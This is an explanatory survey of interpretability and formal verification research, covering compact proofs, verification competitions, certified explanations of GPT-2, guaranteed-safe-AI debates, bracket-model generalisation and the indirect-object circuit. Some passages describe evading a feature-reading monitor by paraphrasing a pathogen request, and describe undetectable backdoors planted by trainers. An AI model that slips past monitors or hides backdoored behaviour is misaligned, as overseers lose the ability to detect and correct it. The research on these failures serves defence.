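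Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention was close to the single pattern. A loose bound can therefore be a sign that an explanation is less faithful than it looks. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that this test works for any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

### Trying to automate the proofs

Later work applied the method to networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But researchers still had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid this by using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe many layers at once with one shared set of features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the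 model it describes.

The procedure tracks how far the crosscoder's description may have drifted from the real activations:

error after layer *l* ≤ *K* × (error after layer *l* − 1) + new error in layer *l*

*K* is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If *K* were 2 in each of 20 layers, an error in the first could grow about a millionfold by the end. Each layer also adds new error, partly because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof treats each neuron as though only its strongest feature mattered.

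The experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the signal at a neuron. An extra penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. The resulting bounds are useful for a single MLP layer, but for the full model they are still vacuous, meaning that they would hold even if the model were useless.

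Language models have too many possible inputs to check one by one. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. That number doesn't necessarily rule out a proof. The number of operations in the second proof in the table grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the prompt length. Here that would be roughly 10²¹ operations, fewer than it takes to train a large language model. But the proof's shortcut relies on a very simple task and a single attention head, and nobody has found a comparable argument for a model whose answer may depend on the meaning of the whole prompt.

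### Verifying a small region around one input

A separate field, neural network verification, proves properties of networks without trying to explain them. A verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the output, then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. The most common property is local robustness (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). For example, if a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat, the verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε.

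The simplest method computes the range of values that each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results, which gives 2*x*₁, so the true range is again −2 to 2. But a method that tracks only the ranges ignores that the two results depend on the same inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4. The same kind of overestimate weakens the compact proofs, and it also grows with depth.

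Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the original input. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem into cases, for example one where a ReLU neuron is active and one where it is zero. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, though a good verifier can rule out most of them without checking each one.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which gives a theoretical reason to expect some hard cases. This means that a counterexample is easy to check once found, but a method that could always find one quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

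The proof of this result rests on the fact that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose that inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and the puzzle includes the clause "A or B or not C". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Other neurons can combine the clauses and rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. Asking whether the network can ever give a certain output is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

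The field's annual competition gives a good idea of its current scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Some of the main types are:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |
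| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when pixels change by up to 1/255 of their range |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions throughout given ranges of flight data |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |

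The competition's problems for VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, date from 2022. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the largest a year earlier. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads, and replaced one standard component, to make verification easier. The properties that cover every possible state mostly involve networks with only a few inputs.

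Even networks trained to be easy to verify lose a lot of accuracy. One image classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but at ε = 2/255 the leading verifier could prove the label correct and stable for only 66.0% of the test images. A version trained for ε = 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5% at that range. Across six such networks, the verifier failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

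The verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a network may behave slightly differently from its mathematical description when an input is very close to a boundary.

### Proofs about explanations of GPT-2

Researchers have begun to use verification on mechanistic explanations. If a head attends to a repeated name in one sentence, a verifier can try to prove that the head will still do so when the sentence's internal representation changes slightly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

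They compared two heads in the first layer that earlier researchers had described as both detecting repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they let every number in the tokens' initial representations vary by up to 0.0005. They could prove that one head would keep attending most to the same token in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. The second head was already less consistent without any changes, attending to the expected word in 36 of the 60. Still, they could not have found this difference in robustness by inspecting only the original sentences.

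The certified region around a sentence is so small that it contains no other sentence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a range of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For deeper layers, the method also relies on an error term estimated by sampling, so those results are not strictly guaranteed.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used larger regions, built from the synonyms of each word in a sentence, to examine whether sparse autoencoders remain faithful to the model when the wording changes. In their example, someone monitors a model by reading its active features. A request about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", but after a slight paraphrase the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the monitor lets the request through.

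When one word in GPT-2's input was swapped for a synonym, roughly 11 of the 20 strongest features stayed the same, on average across layers. After a full paraphrase, only about 5 did. In one early layer, the researchers proved that the autoencoder's error typically stays below 1 on every coordinate. But rewording the sentence can change the model's activations by about that much, so the error may be as large as the change a monitor needs to detect. The errors were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that much of this was real and not the result of a loose bound in the proof.

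Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest under rewording. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, which changed its predicted next token after 21% of the single-word swaps. The proofs cover one layer at a time, starting from regions built around sampled activations. No proof yet connects the regions from one layer to the next, so there is no guarantee about GPT-2 as a whole.

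### Writing "harmless" as a formula

Every proof so far starts from a condition that someone could write down exactly, such as "the output is the largest of the four numbers". Nobody knows how to write down such a condition for "harmless in every context". Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who reads it, what they already know and what else they have asked. A paragraph on growing bacteria may belong in a school textbook, yet help someone who already has a dangerous strain. A faster verifier would not help, because there would still be no exact condition to check.

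The sentence classifiers in the verification competition show how much is lost when sentences are turned into something a verifier can check. Researchers took sentences from two datasets, one about medical advice and one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. They generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn these into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier then has to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label.

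That condition is precise, but it differs from the one people care about. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and most points inside the box probably don't correspond to any sentence. The label comes from a dataset, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The same problem arises if developers define a harmless answer as one that a separate classifier approves. They would have a formula, but any mistake in the classifier would become part of the specification.

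Narrower properties are easier to specify. For example, a developer could state exactly that a model must never output a particular password. But that condition would not rule out hints from which someone could work out the password.

Even when the condition is clear, hidden behaviour can be difficult to detect. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that whoever trains certain simple kinds of network can hide behaviour in them that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems about high-dimensional lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe. If they are, no efficient method can expose hidden behaviour in every network, though this does not rule out proofs about networks that developers build to be checked.

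### Checking the action instead of the network

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

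The best version of this idea proves things about what the large network produces, rather than about the network itself. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a chemical plant and writes a proof that the temperature will never exceed a limit. A small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects the controller if the proof fails. The AI system may be impossible to understand, or even hostile, but it can't get an unsafe controller past the checker as long as the world model and the specification are right. Developers therefore don't need a mechanistic explanation of the AI system. The method works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

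Something like this already exists on a very small scale. One benchmark in the verification competition concerns a neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor drone. The task is to prove, using a second network as a certificate, that the controller returns the drone to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. To make the problem manageable, the proposers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with another small network trained to approximate them. A successful proof would therefore apply to the approximation, and to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

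That dependence is central to Andrew Dickson's criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules that a verifier could reason from. Even with such rules, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. He says engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

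The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require understanding cells at a level the speaker compares to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who limited themselves to verified tools would have to compete with others who were building generally capable AI.

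Advocates accept many of Dickson's specific points but consider the limited past use of formal verification weak evidence about its future. They say that engineers have rarely used formal methods because writing proofs by hand takes so much work, and that AI will remove much of that work. They also expect much more powerful adversaries within a decade, against which ordinary testing may not be enough.

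This reply is convincing about the resources required, but the framework still needs an accurate world model. It looks most promising where people have built the environment to follow exact rules, as in software and computer chips. Even there, engineers often verify smaller parts of a chip formally and test the complete design by simulation. The framework looks least promising for a general chatbot, because a chatbot's effects on the world depend mostly on what people do after reading its answers, and the world model would have to predict that behaviour.

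### What AI can now prove

The effort required for formal proofs has fallen very quickly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for two landmark projects from before AI could help. Verifying CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, took about three person-years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

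According to Anthropic, Claude agents produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

AI is having a similar effect on software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads existing code, decides which properties to prove and writes the proofs with almost no human help. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Microsoft is using Lean to verify its main cryptographic library, working from the code as its engineers wrote it. In slides published by Lean (2026), an engineer on that project says they are "verifying code faster than we can write it". However,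 *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) notes that verified code is still rare in production because it is expensive.

A proof about a program also doesn't cover whatever the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed large numbers of automatically generated inputs to a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. The test exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct.

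The change so far is much smaller for network weights. AI can help build verifiers. One team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create a tool called vibecheck in two months, and it came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. But vibecheck faces the same worst-case difficulty as the other verifiers, and the largest network in the competition was the same as the year before.

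Ordinary programs are easier to verify than neural networks because a programmer usually had a reason to think the code would work, and a proof can often follow that reason. Training provides no such reason for a network's weights, so someone has to discover one, and some behaviour may have no short explanation. A proof also needs an exact statement of its goal, as Fermat's Last Theorem had, and nobody can yet state exactly what it means for a chatbot to be harmless.

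AI might still change this by finding explanations as well as proofs. Gross and colleagues worked largely by hand to devise their 102 strategies for a network with one attention head, and AI agents could try far more ideas on far larger models. A good test would be to give the agents a trained network that people have failed to explain and ask for a useful bound that takes much less computation than checking every input. Until agents pass a test like that, proofs offer the clearest benefit for AI safety when applied to the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that limits which files it can read or which commands it can run. Developers can state exactly what that code should do, and guarantees about it don't depend on understanding the model.

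## Predicting which rule 270 small transformers will follow on unseen strings

Li and colleagues made their main attempt to predict behaviour from attention patterns on 270 transformers that classify strings of brackets. The models have 53,000 to 153,000 parameters.

### Two rules that agree on the training data

Each model reads up to 40 opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. The training labels fit two different rules. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, as they do in "(())" or "()()". Reading from the left, this means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones:

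counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

Here o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*, and *n* is the length of the string. The two rules disagree about "())(":

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule gives true. But its first three brackets include one more closing bracket than opening brackets, so the nesting rule gives false. The researchers kept all strings on which the two rules disagree out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get every one right with either rule.

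They then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. These strings use the same symbols as the training strings and have similar lengths, so they are out-of-distribution in only one respect. A model scores 100% accuracy if it follows the nesting rule and rejects them all, and 0% if it follows the counting rule and accepts them all.

Each model had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer, and was trained with one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so an ordinary test would hardly have distinguished them.

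The models behaved very differently from one another on the new strings. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random seed moved accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. When the researchers grouped the models by their answers, they found one cluster that counts, one that tends towards nesting, and a third they had not expected. The counting cluster is the most uniform, with 66 models that accepted every new string, 61 of which have a single layer. The nesting cluster is less uniform. Only three models rejected every new string and 28 rejected at least 90%, while the three-layer models ended up almost anywhere between the two rules.

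The 18 models in the third cluster answer true whenever an unfamiliar string begins with an opening bracket. They accept "())(" and reject "))((". On familiar strings, this shortcut would give the wrong answer for about half of those that should be marked false, so the models can't have been relying on it there. All 18 have one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models later learned to override it, but only on familiar strings. Many one-layer models that ended up counting do seem to have used the same shortcut earlier in training. If Li and colleagues are right, a mechanism with no detectable effect on any ordinary test can still determine what a model does with an unfamiliar input.

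### Heads that track where the nesting breaks

A model gives its answer at a marker that follows the last bracket, so the researchers looked at how much each head attends from there to each bracket. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point. In "())(" the only violation is the third bracket.

A head tracks violations on a string if its attention separates them perfectly from the other brackets. Either every violation gets more attention than every other bracket, or every violation gets less. A hierarchical head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Nearly all such heads follow one of two patterns:

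- A violation-detecting head always pays more attention to the violations. On "())(" it favours the third bracket.
- A sign-matching head looks for brackets that resemble the last one. If the last bracket is a violation, the head favours violations, and otherwise it favours the rest. On "())(" it favours the first, second and fourth brackets.

Of the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% have only sign-matching heads, 9% have only violation-detecting heads and 8% have both. The intuition behind the prediction is that a model that tracks where the nesting breaks is probably using the nesting rule, even though it could score perfectly in training without it.

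Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most of them had such a head, so its absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned to nest.

### Comparison with cheaper predictors

Those percentages describe models the researchers had already studied. For a fairer test, they fitted predictors on 150 models and applied them to the other 120, repeating this for 50 random splits. In a harder version, they held out every model with one combination of depth and weight decay. The scores below are the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

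| Predictor | Unseen models, familiar training settings | Unseen models, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last predictor uses no information from inside the model. It easily outperforms the others when other models with the same settings are available to learn from, but it is almost useless with new settings. The attention patterns still carry some information in that case, which is an argument for looking inside the model.

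It is less clear that the explanation added much. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the average position a head attends to, involve no knowledge of nesting, yet they did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The heads' advantage is that a person can see why they should be a sign of nesting.

None of the three predictors is needed here, because anyone can run the model on a few dozen strings like "())(" and see its answers in a fraction of a second. The definition of a hierarchical head already uses the nesting rule, so a researcher who can look for such heads can also write strings that separate the two rules. The experiment does show that it is possible to predict from a model's internals which rule it will follow. Such predictions would be more useful where people suspect that a model might be following either of two rules but can't produce an input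 that separates them.

### Seventy-nine models that form questions

The current version of the paper adds a second task, in which 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, turn a statement into a yes/no question. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training data, these are always the same word.

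The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two groups on sentences like this one.

The sign here is a head in the first three layers that, just before the question begins, puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 have such a head. About 76% of those 59 favoured the main auxiliary in new sentences, making up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that roughly 8 of the 20 models without the head (40%) also favoured it. Predictions from this sign scored 0.76 on held-out models, against 0.72 for the general statistics.

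The effect is weaker than with brackets, but the evidence is cleaner in one way. These models share the same training settings and differ essentially only in their random seeds, so depth and weight decay could not have predicted which rule each model would follow.

### What happened when the researchers removed the patterns

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model worse at nesting. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. A transformer can in principle still check nesting under this restriction.

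In the question-forming models, flattening only the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed accuracy on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed at 100% in every model. These heads predicted which rule a model would follow, but there was no sign that the model depended on them to follow it.

In the bracket models, disabling violation-detecting heads made models worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but disabling sign-matching heads made models better at it. Models with sign-matching heads are more likely to follow the nesting rule, yet the heads seem to interfere with following it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers disabled one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. They suggest that sign-matching heads might be a side effect of learning to nest,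 or might malfunction on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes them more common.

For this comparison, however, the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the predictions relied on their behaviour on familiar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. One possible reason is that heads change what they attend to. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. So the finding that a predictive head can suppress its own rule applies to heads that someone could identify only after seeing the new strings. These heads are still associated with nesting, since 94% of the models with a head that was hierarchical on the new strings rejected most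 of those strings.

The effect of an ablation also depended on the data. On familiar strings, flattening all the attention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. The low correlation may also partly reflect noise, since the effects on familiar strings hardly varied. A researcher who ablated these heads on familiar strings and saw no effect would have been wrong to conclude that they didn't matter.

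The same ambiguity could affect claims about bias. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the translation masculine. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it is just following the text. No experiment on similar text can settle this. It takes a sentence about a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor, just as it takes a string like "())(" to distinguish counting from nesting.

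### Whether an explanation has to be true

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used the bracket task in an earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, to argue that intervening on a model is not the only way to explain its behaviour. The later paper concludes that predicting a model's behaviour and finding its causes are separate aims, and that success at one doesn't require success at the other.

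Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. An instrumentalist judges a concept by how well it predicts observations, whether or not it names something real. Li and colleagues point out that other sciences often work with correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, which is useful to know before an operation whatever the mechanism is.

A realist wants an explanation to do more than predict. On the view that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls "mechanistic realism", a network implements a particular algorithm, and an explanation is right or wrong about what that algorithm is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build this view into their definition of the field. They require a mechanistic explanation to refer to things that really exist in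 the model, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and match the model's own intermediate steps. By that standard, a correlation between having a hierarchical head and nesting doesn't explain why a model nests.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to care whether a correlation counts as an "explanation". A correlation may stop holding when conditions change, and in safety-critical uses people need to know in advance when that will happen. In the bracket models, depth, width and weight decay predicted the rule with a score of 0.95, which gave no warning that the score would fall to 0.54 with new settings. Someone who understood why those settings favour nesting might have predicted the drop.

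The same experiment is a problem for realists too, because the causal evidence from familiar strings didn't carry over well either. Joshi and colleagues accept that an ablation supports claims only about the conditions in which it was tested. To avoid this problem, a causal account would have to include the conditions under which a sign-matching head will switch to favouring violations, which Li and colleagues leave to future work, even for models this small. The bracket result also may not be typical, since Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a distinctive causal role were the most reliable predictors of a language model's errors.

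*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) offers a position between the two. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns" to argue that linguistic structure can be real even if no circuit in a brain or network hard-codes it. On this view, "this model nests" would be true of a model that rejects nearly all badly nested strings, whichever attention heads are responsible. This seems to fit the results best, since the researchers predicted a rule and not a mechanism. But it doesn't resolve the practical worry, because a real pattern can still break down on the next kind of input.

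### Applying this to one large model

A developer with a single frontier model would need evidence from other models to judge how far to trust a sign like a hierarchical head. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks which models count as comparable. For most large models, nobody has released versions trained with different random seeds, and existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Trott studied the simple case of heads that attend to the previous token, in nine versions each of four language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at a very consistent time, after about 2 billion tokens of training text, but their position in the network varied even between versions of the same model. Some regularities may therefore carry over from small models to larger ones, though a rule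 that names a particular layer and head probably would not. Trott did not test whether the heads predict behaviour.

Comparing models is more practical when a developer has several candidates to choose from. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would cope with a new visual style. For each class of object, they extracted the circuit a model uses in different styles and compared the results:

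score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

A model scores well if it recognises dogs in much the same way across styles, and in a different way from horses. On one benchmark, ranking models by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their actual ranking on styles left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best of three methods that compare activations. Circuits, which are supposed to capture causes, were therefore better predictors here than activation patterns. But the score can only rank models, not predict how accurate any one of them will be. The proof that the ranking is reliable also assumes that better models score higher, which the researchers could check only on models whose accuracy they had measured.

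A developer could train many small models as stand-ins for a large one. Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less at larger scale, which would reduce the need to train many models. But they also expect individual heads to matter less, which would make signs like the ones they found harder to find. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task on language models in ordinary use, asking AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

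## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and what happens when the prompts change

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this. The model is tiny compared with current ones, but researchers still test new methods on this task, so there is unusually good evidence about how well the explanation holds for other prompts.

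### How the model picks "Mary"

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model in effect follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the remaining name.

They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they found by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, then checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" weakened. After finding the heads that affect the model's output directly, they searched for the heads that feed into those.

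| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect the repeated "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
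| Negative name-mover | 2 | Make the name they attend to less likely |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, but the position has more effect, so their signal is closer to "ignore the name in that position" than to "ignore John".

When the researchers switched off all three name movers, backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying, so the model's score on the task fell by only 5%.

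### How well the circuit matched the model

On 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To compare the circuit with the model, Wang and colleagues used the difference between the logarithms of the two names' probabilities:

score = log P(Mary) − log P(John)

The model's average score was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, the score was 87% of the original. They left the MLPs running and did not explain what the MLPs contribute, although the model could not do the task without them.

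The researchers also checked that every head in the circuit was useful, and each one accounted for at least 1% of the original score. The circuit did worse on a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting scores. The two scores were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The model can apparently do the task in ways the circuit leaves out.

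### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives her something. On these prompts, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

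This is a successful prediction about unfamiliar inputs, though they differ from the originals by only one sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and checking them takes a fraction of a second. The three steps also predict a worse result than Wang and colleagues found, since with both names discarded the model should have done no better than chance.

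Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked into why it wasn't. They compared the model with the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, using the same score as Wang and colleagues:

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
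| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A score of 2.12 means that "Mary" gets about 89% of the two names' combined probability, so the model still favours the right answer even though the three steps don't give one. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the full model.

The cause was the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the connections that carry the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but not those for a second "Mary". When the circuit was isolated on the new prompts, it therefore could not detect that "Mary" was also repeated. It suppressed "John" and was nearly always right. In the full model, some of the same heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

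The explanation thus led to two different predictions for the new prompts. The written steps implied that the model would guess, and the isolated circuit implied that it would answer almost perfectly. The model's actual performance fell between the two.

The individual heads carried over much better. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the search on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads in the same roles and all 110 original connections, plus 10 new ones for each extra "Mary". These larger circuits reached nearly 80% of the model's score. The model seems to choose between the repeated names partly by their order, since one previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name came first. So the original circuit was a good guide to which heads would matter on the new prompts, but not to how often the model would be right.

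### Failures that averages hide

A circuit can also fail on ordinary prompts without much effect on its average score. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst cases. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical.

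For the indirect-object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. If the model were certain of the next word, these figures would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of about 1 in 170 and 1 in 2.3 million, respectively. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. The prompts used only eight objects, so other objects could produce larger divergences.

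This test is harsher than the original one because it compares probabilities for every possible next word, not just two names, and because the replacement activations often came from sentences about a different place and object. Some of the divergence may therefore have little to do with choosing between names.

Another circuit in GPT-2 small did much better on the same test. It completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its worst divergence was 5.31, and its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. The explanation is more useful because people could foresee these cases, which involved starting years late in the century and so had few valid answers.

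### Simplified models that fail on new data

To understand what an individual head does, researchers often simplify the activations it works with. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new data (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to the few dimensions along which they vary most.

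The simplified model, reduced to only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone using the simplified model to predict the original's behavior would have expected failures that didn't happen.

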